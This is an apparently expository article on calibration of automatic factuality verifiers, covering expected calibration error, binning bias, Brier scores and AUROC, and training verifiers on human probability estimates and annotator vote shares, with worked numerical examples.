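# Expected Calibration Error as a Training Target for Automatic Factuality Verifiers

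## Confidence scores and calibration error

A factuality verifier is a model that takes a claim, often with some evidence, and returns a score for how likely the claim is to be true. Developers use verifiers to screen chatbot answers, check summaries against their source documents and flag statements for human review. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can safely be read as a probability only if the verifier is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the claims it scores at 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other score.

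Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a set of scores is from being calibrated. It reduces calibration to one number, which makes it an obvious target. A developer can adjust a verifier's scores, or train the verifier itself, until the number is small. It is harder to settle whether the resulting scores should be called probabilities of truth. That depends on whose probability is meant, and on whether scores fitted to one kind of claim stay calibrated when the subject or wording changes.

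### Documents, memory and search

Many verifiers check a claim only against a supplied document. Much of this work follows *MiniCheck* (2024), by Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett. Their verifier reads a document and a sentence and outputs 1 for "supported" or 0 for "unsupported". If there are several documents, only one needs to support the sentence. The best version had 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. "Unsupported" covers both claims that the document contradicts and claims that it doesn't address, so a score near 0 doesn't mean that the claim is false. A score near 1 means that the document supports the claim, but the document itself may be unreliable.

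MiniCheck came with a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, in which human annotators had labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by its document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the top five places on the leaderboard had been taken by "decision models," which answer a typed question with a probability instead of generating text. The best of them averaged 79.45 percent, and Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models, reached 79.51. These figures are balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

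Other verifiers get no document. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating the probability that a claim is correct from its text and what the model learned in training. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris," a good verifier of this kind might return 0.98. A third design searches selectively. *EAVer* (2026) instructs a model to split a long answer into single claims, tag each as high, medium or low confidence, group them by subject, and run a search only for groups that contain a medium or low tag. An overconfident tag can therefore leave a wrong claim unsearched.

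All of these differ from a model's confidence in its own answer, although the techniques overlap. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose answers to questions and then give the probability, "P(True)," that a proposed answer was correct. They found this harder for models than rating ready-made options, since models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. A verifier has to judge claims from any author, and it may use evidence the author lacked.

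Scores based on external verification or textual entailment seem to be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence, though not always. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their own claims with an external verifier's score, the fraction of checked claims that passed. On the same 958 items, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.139 and the verifier's score had an ECE of 0.093. On biographies, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 for a score based on textual entailment, against 0.09 to 0.23 for stated confidence. The entailment score had the lower ECE for four of the five models, but for GPT-4o its ECE was 0.15, against 0.09 for stated confidence.

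### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of confidence scores is a classifier. MiniCheck produces a continuous score, which its developers convert to a yes-or-no output with a threshold of 0.5, and users can read the score directly. The page for a larger successor, Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, gives an example in which a one-sentence document describes students meeting in the school library to study for final exams. The claim that the students are preparing for an examination scores 0.984, while the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.011. A classifier can also use a language model's internal activations. The one developed by Vazhentsev and colleagues computes a probability of truth at each of the model's middle layers and combines these probabilities. In their tests on nine datasets, methods of this kind often beat those that use only output probabilities.

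Output probabilities are still the natural choice for a general language model prompted to say whether a claim is true. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that express "true" and do the same for "false." Dividing the "true" total by the sum of both would give the claim's probability of truth. Wang and colleagues instead use the absolute difference between the totals to measure the model's certainty in its verdict. A claim with 0.05 on "true" and 0.95 on "false" has a probability of truth of 0.05 but a certainty of 0.90, so calibration has to be measured separately for each quantity.

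Token probabilities also have practical problems. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts in JSON, a structured data format common in automated pipelines. Between 99.4 and 100 percent of the probabilities were above 0.999, which leaves almost no variation to calibrate. As of March 2026, Anthropic didn't provide token probabilities for any version of Claude, and OpenAI didn't provide them when its reasoning models were reasoning. The text before an answer can also change the answer's probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models and changed only the text in front of each one, which raised the average score from 0.149 to 0.732. The experiment used models' own answers to questions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for verifiers, but a verifier that reads token probabilities is open to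 the same problem.

One can also ask any model to state its confidence as a number, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that these numbers mostly fall between 80 and 100 percent and are mostly multiples of five. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and found that its stated confidence in its verdicts had an ECE of about 0.235. Their method, which combines token certainty with a check on the consistency of the model's explanations, reduced the ECE to 0.129, which is still high.

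The remaining option is to run the model several times. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) looks for made-up statements by sampling several responses and treating agreement as a sign of fact, on the reasoning that a model tends to repeat what it has learned more consistently than what it makes up. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) repeats the verdict itself, averaging 10 runs per claim for each of 11 models. If every run returns a plain yes or no, the average can take only 11 values. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that agreement scores are coarse in general and that their precision depends on the number of samples. A more serious limitation is that a model can make the same mistake every time and still score 1.0, however many samples are taken.

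### Three things people mean by a probability of truth

A score needs something to match, and "the human probability that this claim is true" could refer to at least three quantities.

The probability that a claim is true could be a frequency. People label many claims true or false, and the probability is the share of true ones among claims that are alike in some respect. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the textbook example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. For a verifier, claims are alike if they have about the same score. The frequency describes the whole group, since each claim in it is either true or false.

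A confidence score could represent the share of annotators who call a claim true. If 70 of 100 people call it true, the value is 0.70. Pavlovic describes a version of calibration based on this, in which, on every item, the model's probability for each label must equal the share of people who chose it. This is stricter than matching a frequency across many items, because an error on one item can't cancel an error on another, but it requires a lot of annotation.

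A confidence score could also be one person's degree of belief, given as a number when they are asked how sure they are. Researchers have collected datasets of such estimates, but these reflect the beliefs of the people who gave them, and people can be overconfident too.

The share of annotators who vote "true," their degree of belief, and the frequency with which similar claims are true can all differ for the same claim. Suppose ten people each think a claim is 60 percent likely to be true and, when forced to choose, all vote "true." The annotator share is 1.0 and the degree of belief is 0.6. If a researcher then collects every claim that received ten votes out of ten and finds that 85 percent of them are true, the frequency is 0.85. No single score can equal all three. How often a statement appears in text is a fourth quantity, and *Hearsay or Fact?* separates the rate at which an answer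 occurs from the probability that an event holds.

Researchers normally compute ECE from true-or-false labels, so it compares confidence scores with how often claims given those scores are labeled true. A low ECE does not directly show whether the scores match the share of annotators who would call a claim true, or how strongly anyone believes it.

### A worked example

To compute ECE, sort the claims into bins by score. In each bin, take the average score and the share of claims that are true, and note the gap between them. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of claims in it:

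$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{true}(B_m)-\mathrm{score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of claims, M the number of bins, B_m the set of claims in bin m, true(B_m) the share of them that are true, and score(B_m) their average score. Papers on question answering write "accuracy" instead of true(B_m) because their scores refer to whether an answer is correct.

Imagine a verifier that has scored 100 claims and used only three values.

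| Score | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12, which means the score differs from the observed share of true claims by 12 percentage points on average. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. The points for 0.95 and 0.70 are below it because those scores are too high, and the point for 0.20 is above it because that score is too low.

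Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each claim's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Each of the 32 true claims scored at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, and each of the 8 false ones adds 0.95², or 0.9025, for a total of 7.3. The claims scored at 0.70 add 7.5 and those at 0.20 add 6.6. The sum over all 100 claims is 21.4, so the Brier score is 0.214.

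Part of that 0.214 comes from miscalibration. Squaring the gaps in the table and weighting them as before gives 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.015. Replacing the three scores with the observed shares, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, would remove this part and lower the Brier score to 0.199. The rest remains because each score covers a mixture of true and false claims, and changing the three values cannot reduce it further.

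*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The remainder is uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of true claims in the whole set. Here the base rate is 0.59, so uncertainty is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares of true claims spread out around the base rate. Here it is 0.043, so the remainder is 0.242 − 0.043, or 0.199.

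If another verifier gives all 100 claims a score of 0.59, they land in one bin, the average score equals the share of true claims, and ECE is exactly 0. Its Brier score is 0.242, worse than the previous verifier's 0.214. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains the difference: the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which matters when a verifier is trained to minimize it.

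### The trouble with bins

The same verifier can get a different ECE depending on how its scores are binned. The example had only three score values, so it required no decision about bins, but real verifiers spread their scores out, and someone has to choose the boundaries. If all 100 claims in the example go into a single bin, the average score is 0.65 and the true share is 0.59, which gives an ECE of 0.06. This is half the earlier figure because scores that are too low at the bottom of the range now offset scores that are too high at the top. If the scores instead differ by tiny amounts and every claim gets its own bin, the share of true claims in each bin is 0 or 1, and ECE rises to 0.344.

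Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, call the choice of bins fairly arbitrary and warn that it lets an analyst fudge the results, on purpose or by accident. They also prove that when bins become very narrow and the number of claims in each stays limited, the expected error never falls to zero, even for perfectly calibrated scores. They prefer measures that add up the differences between outcome and score in order of score, with no bins to choose. (Their version of ECE weights each bin by its width, so its values aren't comparable with those from the formula above.)

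Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated verifier will usually have an ECE above zero. A bin of 30 claims, each with a 0.70 probability of being true, usually won't contain exactly 21 true ones, and since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If the three scores in the example were perfectly calibrated, ECE on 100 claims would still average about 0.05. An ECE of 0.12 should be compared with that average, not with 0.

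In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the size of this distortion. Because the true calibration error of a real model is unknown, they fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidence scores and another for how accuracy rose with confidence. They could calculate the true error from these curves. They then drew simulated datasets of various sizes, estimated the error on each in the usual way and compared the average estimate with the true error.

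The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are what calibration training aims to produce. Most researchers use bins of equal width, such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. When most scores are high, nearly all the claims fall into the top bin and the other bins hold very few. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of claims, gave consistently less biased estimates. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest adding equal-mass bins for as long as the observed accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

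They worked with image classifiers and a squared version of ECE, so their numbers are only a guide for text verifiers. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect the true error only if it exceeded 10 percent. Detecting a 2 percent error took more than 10,000 examples. By that standard, only one of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact's 29,320-claim test set, RAGTruth with 16,371 claims, is large enough to reveal a 2 percent error by itself. WiCE, with 358 claims, is too small to reliably reveal even a 10 percent error. Many comparisons of verifiers depend on ECE differences of a few hundredths, which can be noise on small datasets.

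### Ranking is something else

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) tends to appear alongside ECE. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Kadavath and colleagues describe it as "indifferent to calibration."

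The 100 claims form 2,419 possible pairs of one true and one false claim. The verifier scores the true claim higher in 1,434 pairs and gives both the same score in 661, for an AUROC of 0.73. The table compares the original scores with three replacements.

| Scores given to the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.70, 0.20 (original) | 0.12 | 0.214 | 0.73 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 (observed shares) | 0 | 0.199 | 0.73 |
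| 0.475, 0.35, 0.10 (original, halved) | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.73 |
| 0.59 for every claim | 0 | 0.242 | 0.50 |

Halving every score ruins calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. A constant score can have zero ECE even though its ranking is no better than chance. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this case as a reason to report both measures, as does *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

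In real data, too, ranking can improve without calibration improving. When Kim and Kang changed the text in front of the answers, the average AUROC of the token scores rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so they ranked answers much better, but their average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4-mini, their confidence score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better when the model checked whether an attribution was present than when it checked whether the attribution was accurate (AUROC 0.902 against 0.726). But its ECE was worse on the presence check (0.115 against 0.046).

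Whether AUROC or calibration matters more depends on how a system is used, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration more useful in deployment. Hobbs and Hinson's system skips its slowest model when the two faster ones are both highly confident that a claim is supported. This happened for 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims, and the verdict was right for 98.7 percent of them. For this shortcut, the scores only have to rank the safe claims highest, because the designers can set the cutoff by trial. Someone weighing the harm of publishing a false statement against the effort of checking it needs a score that is accurate as a probability.

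## Learning from people's probability estimates

Developers can get scores that work as probabilities by having people grade claims on a scale and training a verifier to reproduce the grades. GPT-judge, a verifier from 2021, was based on such grades, but its developers converted them to true-or-false labels before training. Other researchers have kept the numerical grades, mostly for short statements about everyday scenes.

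### TruthfulQA's grades

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They graded language models' answers themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer. For each answer, they chose one of 13 descriptions, each with a fixed score. A plainly true answer scored 1.0, a mostly true one 0.9, a hedged but true one 0.8, a mixture of true and false 0.1, and a false one 0.

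Lin and colleagues stretch the meaning of their score when they write that it "can be interpreted as the probability the statement is true." Their example of a 0.9 is the claim that a smashed mirror will shatter into a million pieces. Nobody is 90 percent sure of that claim, which is a slight exaggeration, and the grade measures how close it comes to the truth. The answer "I have no comment" scored 1.0 because it asserts nothing false.

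They then counted every score of 0.5 or more as "true" and the rest as "false." This made the grading more consistent, since it no longer mattered whether a grader had picked "true" or "mostly true." It also counted answers with no truth value (0.5) as true and self-contradictory answers (0.49) as false. For the smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the graders' average score was 0.408, yet 58 percent of the answers counted as true. A verifier perfectly calibrated on the binary labels would therefore give those answers an average score of 0.58.

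GPT-judge is a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on about 22,400 answers labeled true or false. They wrote 6,900 of the answers themselves, and language models generated the rest. GPT-judge's score is the probability it assigns to the token "yes" when asked whether an answer is true. Lin and colleagues tested it by training it on answers from three model families and evaluating it on answers from a fourth.

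TruthfulQA reports that GPT-judge is 90 to 96 percent accurate, but in the full results its accuracy was below 90 percent for 9 of the 19 combinations of model and prompt, and fell to 79.8 percent when GPT-3 wrote in the style of a blog post. On answers written by a person, its accuracy was 89.5 percent, lower than the 94 percent it would have reached by calling every answer true. GPT-judge had trouble with long and qualified answers, which people tend to write. Its training data also included every test question, paired with other answers, so these figures don't show how accurate it would be on new subjects.

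Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for GPT-3's answers but gave no ECE. In about 40 percent of cases, "yes" wasn't among the most likely next tokens, and they recorded a 0, so an unlikely claim and a nearly impossible one could get the same score.

Researchers still use language models to judge TruthfulQA answers. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) extended the benchmark to Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish and found that these judges agreed with human evaluators more closely than multiple-choice scores did. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin replaced the multiple-choice version because of a flaw that could inflate scores (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*).

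### Probabilities from a slider

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked people for probabilities directly. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). One premise in SNLI, the dataset they used, is "A man is singing into a microphone." SNLI labels as neutral both the hypothesis that he is performing on stage and the hypothesis that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged the first 84 percent likely and the second 0.6 percent likely.

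The annotators were crowd workers who saw five pairs at a time, each with a slider of 10,000 steps. A logistic curve turned the slider's position x into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-5000)}}$$

β sets the steepness of the curve, and its value differed between the lower and upper halves of the scale. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a small movement near either end barely changes the probability. This let annotators distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance. Chen and colleagues chose the design because people are more sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1 percent than to that between 50 and 51 percent.

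Two workers rated each pair. If their sliders were more than 2,000 steps apart, a third worker rated it too, and the average of the answers became the label. The result was 61,597 labeled pairs, 55,517 of them for training.

Workers first had to pass a test on statements with known odds. Three were easy, such as a coin landing heads, where an answer between 0.375 and 0.625 was acceptable. Seven harder ones came from *Book of Odds*, a popular reference book. Across the whole test, a worker's answers also had to have a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with the correct ones. Forty workers passed. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a worker who put every hard probability too high could still pass.

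The model was BERT, a small language model by today's standards, with a final layer that outputs one number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for true-or-false labels, but put the human estimate y where the 0 or 1 would normally go:

$$\ell(y,\hat y)=-y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the model's output ŷ is (ŷ − y) / (ŷ(1 − ŷ)), which is zero only when ŷ equals y. If the model can't tell several pairs apart, it minimizes the loss by outputting the average of the human estimates for them. Squared error worked about as well. Both losses are proper scoring rules, but here they train the model to match the annotators' estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

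The table gives results on the development set, the only set for which Chen and colleagues also measured human agreement. Spearman correlation compares the order of the scores, and mean squared error compares their values.

| Source of the estimates | Pearson | Spearman | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that saw only the hypothesis | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.109 |
| Model trained on about 500,000 category labels | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.109 |
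| Model trained on 55,517 human estimates | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.075 |
| Model trained on category labels, then estimates | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.069 |
| New answers from the same pool of workers | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.076 |

"Uncertain Natural Language Inference" converts SNLI's categories into training targets by replacing each label with the average human estimate for it: 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. The model learned less from these labels than from the graded estimates, though there were about nine times as many labels. This is decent evidence that collapsing a scale into categories discards information a model can learn from.

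In the last row, a new panel of three workers differed from the original labels by a mean squared error of 0.076, a typical gap of about 28 percentage points. The best model came closer to the labels than the new panel did, probably because it had learned the average tendency of many workers, while each small panel added its own noise. The model trained on the human estimates alone also made mistakes that no person would. Given a race car sitting in the pits, it put the chance that the car was going fast at 0.724, while the annotators put it close to zero.

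### Finer numbers from larger models

Today a developer could skip the training and ask a large language model for the probability. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues against this, citing earlier studies in which models' estimates were coarse and favored numbers that are common in text. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) has since measured the preference for multiples of five in two open models. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, multiples of five received more than 92 percent of the probability on the five most likely tokens, though they are only 21 of the 101 possible answers. On a scale from 0 to 20, their share was still between 67 and 70 percent. These results are consistent with the idea that models pick familiar numbers, but don't prove it.

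Wang, Jiang and colleagues avoid number words altogether. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, give each bin a new token of its own and train a language model to spread its probability over these tokens. The final score is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probability of each:

$$\hat y=\sum_j f(b_j)\,p(t_j)$$

Here f(b_j) is the value that represents bin j, and p(t_j) is the probability of its token. If a model assigns probability 0.2 to the bin at 0.65, 0.5 to the bin at 0.75 and 0.3 to the bin at 0.85, the score is 0.76, which is not the value of any bin.

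The target for each training example is a narrow bell curve around the human estimate, divided into the same bins. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over the bins is from the target. Training only the weighted average wouldn't be enough, since a model can average 0.5 by putting all its probability on 0.5 or by putting half on 0 and half on 1.

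The training data have three parts, each with its own term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}+\beta_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{synthetic}}+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}$$

The human part is Chen and colleagues' dataset. For the synthetic part, four open language models reasoned about premise–hypothesis pairs from two other datasets and estimated probabilities. Where their estimates differed widely, another model rated the quality of their reasoning, and each estimate was weighted by its rating. The ranking part contains pairs of statements in which one should be more likely than the other, but gives no probabilities. Its loss is zero for a pair once the more likely statement scores higher by a set margin.

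People's estimates also influence the synthetic labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trusted agreement among the four models because it correlated with closeness to human answers on Chen and colleagues' validation data. They also instructed the rating model to "Think like a human."

They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows Spearman correlations for the largest of these and for the better of two models they prompted without fine-tuning, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the test labels came from people and some from language models.

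| Test | Human estimates only | With synthetic labels | With synthetic labels and rankings | Better prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' data | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Varied topics, including medical texts and fan forums | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.820 | 0.796 |
| Science explanations, reworded to be uncertain | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| Whether an indirect answer means yes | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.734 |

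On the kind of data it was trained on, the model did far better than the prompted models, and better than the human figure of 0.727. But when trained only on human estimates, it did worse than the prompted models on the science explanations and much worse on indirect answers. With the extra data, it did slightly better than they did on both. On CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things that is closer to fact-checking, the full model reached 86.5 percent accuracy as part of a larger reasoning system, compared with 81.1 percent for the better of the prompted models.

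Neither correlation nor accuracy measures calibration. The one calibration test that Wang, Jiang and colleagues report used ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions with several plausible answers each, and gave an ECE of 0.0105. They compared the scores with how often people had given each answer, so this ECE does not measure whether the answers were true. A low ECE is also easier to get on such data than it looks, because when people's choices are spread over many answers, most of the shares are small, and so are most of the possible gaps between scores and shares.

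A later test was much less favorable. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) measured ECE on Chen and colleagues' dataset, using the average human probability in each bin instead of the share of true claims. The 14-billion-parameter model from *Always Tell Me The Odds* had an ECE of 0.147, even though it had been trained on this kind of data. Part of the error may come from a difference in scale, because Wang, Jiang and colleagues had undone the logistic curve in training to make the model more sensitive near 0 and 1. Its outputs therefore follow the slider's position more than the probability. Converting them back would leave the Spearman correlation unchanged but could change the ECE substantially.

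The 2026 project extends the task to sound and video. Four annotators watched news footage and gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent for each of 2,526 video-claim pairs. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bin method, using human estimates for text and the average of five answers from a larger model for audio and video. On text, the trained model's ECE against the human estimates was 0.059 and its mean squared error was 0.057. A prompted model ten times its size had a lower ECE, 0.030, but a higher mean squared error, 0.075. The researchers attribute the low ECE partly to the prompted model using only a few values, which ECE doesn't penalize.

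### If the people are wrong

Training on people's probability estimates brings a model closer to what people believe, but it brings the model closer to the truth only if those people are calibrated. Suppose annotators give an average probability of 0.8 to each of 1,000 similar claims, and 600 of the claims are true. A verifier that has learned to match the annotators gives each claim 0.8, while one that matches the actual frequency gives 0.6.

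| Score for every claim | Squared error against annotators | ECE against annotators | ECE against truth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |

By every measure based on the annotators, the first verifier is perfect and the second is poor. The training loss also favors the first verifier. When y is 0.8, cross-entropy is 0.50 for a score of 0.8 and 0.59 for a score of 0.6. A larger model would only match the 0.8 more closely. Hiring more annotators would remove random noise from the average but not a bias that they share. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018), which introduced the rating method that Chen and colleagues adapted, aimed to reach the annotators' consensus, "biased or otherwise," with less work.

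Annotators may share the same biases. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people confidently get wrong, and its graders needed reference answers and outside sources to avoid the same mistakes. Instructions can also introduce bias. The annotators of the news footage had to judge only what the video supported, and their guidelines said, "When in doubt, lean toward the lower end of the range." A model that copies their numbers will therefore score doubtful claims low, however often such claims turn out to be true.

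We can't measure the size of the bias from Chen and colleagues' data. SNLI doesn't record whether the couple drinking at the bar really were on a date, so we can't check the annotators' estimate of 0.755. TruthfulQA has known answers, but its grades aren't probabilities. Measuring the bias requires claims with both a human probability and a known answer.

Human estimates are still useful when few answers are known. If the true probability is 0.6, the annotators' 0.8 is closer than a single true-or-false label, which is always 0 or 1. But averaging more labels reduces their error. With six similar claims, the observed share of true ones is typically off by 0.2, the same as the annotators' average. With 100, it is typically off by about 0.05, while the annotators' average is still off by 0.2.

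A developer could therefore train on plentiful human estimates, using a smaller set of checked claims to correct the estimates, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. This works as long as people are equally overconfident on every subject. If the claims they rate at 0.8 on another subject are true 90 percent of the time, the correction increases the error from 0.1 to 0.3.

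## Calibration when annotators disagree

A verifier can learn to predict the share of annotators who call a claim true, instead of learning from stated probabilities. ECE is poorly suited to vote shares because researchers usually reduce the votes to a majority label before computing it.

### Why copying the vote looks like miscalibration

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call each of 1,000 claims true. The majority label for every claim is "true," which counts as 1. A verifier that perfectly predicts the share of "true" votes gives each claim 0.60, so its ECE against the majority labels is 0.40. A verifier that gives every claim 1.00 has an ECE of 0, although 40 percent of the annotators disagreed with each label.

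*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes the general argument against measuring ECE with majority labels when annotators disagree. For tasks with several labels, ECE compares the probability of the model's top label with how often that label matches the majority. An "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree. It can reach zero ECE only by moving its probabilities away from the vote shares. Better binning wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from using the majority vote as the label.

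Baan and colleagues want to compare the model's probabilities with the vote shares on each item, and they propose three measures. Entropy calibration error (EntCE) compares how undecided the model and the annotators are. Entropy, H, is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when it is spread evenly, so a negative EntCE means that the model is more decisive than the people. The ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as the annotators do. Distribution calibration error (DistCE) is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares:

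$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x)=H(f(x))-H(\bar\pi(x)),\qquad \mathrm{DistCE}(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x)-\bar\pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

Here f_c(x) is the model's probability for label c on item x, and π̄_c(x) is the share of annotators who chose that label. The table applies the measures to the claim that received 60 votes for "true" and gives entropy in bits.

| Score | Gap from majority label | EntCE | Same order as annotators | DistCE |
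|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.50 | yes | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.97 | yes | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | no | 0.20 |

A score of 0.40 has the same entropy as an annotator vote share of 0.60 but favors the opposite label, so comparing entropies misses the error. With two labels, DistCE is the absolute difference between the score and the vote share.

Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule. This is true if the vote shares are known exactly, but not if each item has a single vote. When 60 percent of people would say "true," the average distance from one random vote is 0.48 for a score of 0.60 and 0.40 for a score of 1.00, so the overconfident verifier again gets the better result. Squared distance avoids this problem because its average is lowest at a score of 0.60.

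### The experiment on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a set of 4,645 items from older language inference datasets. Its developers chose items on which at most three of the original five annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new votes for each. Annotators cast 35 votes for entailment, 31 for neutral and 34 for contradiction on whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing.

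Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on SNLI and tested it on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from SNLI, both before and after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number, here 2.0, which they chose using the test items to show the best the method could do.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
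| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only slightly reduced its distance from the votes. It made the worst predictions less extreme, but the model also matched the annotators almost exactly on fewer items. Baan and colleagues also drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used each label's share of them as its predicted probability. These predictions were far closer to the full vote than those of either version of RoBERTa, though the comparison slightly favors them because the 20 votes were part of the 100.

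ChaosNLI contains only items picked for disagreement, so its oracle ECE of 0.25 is not typical of other data. The oracle's ECE is 0 when annotators are unanimous.

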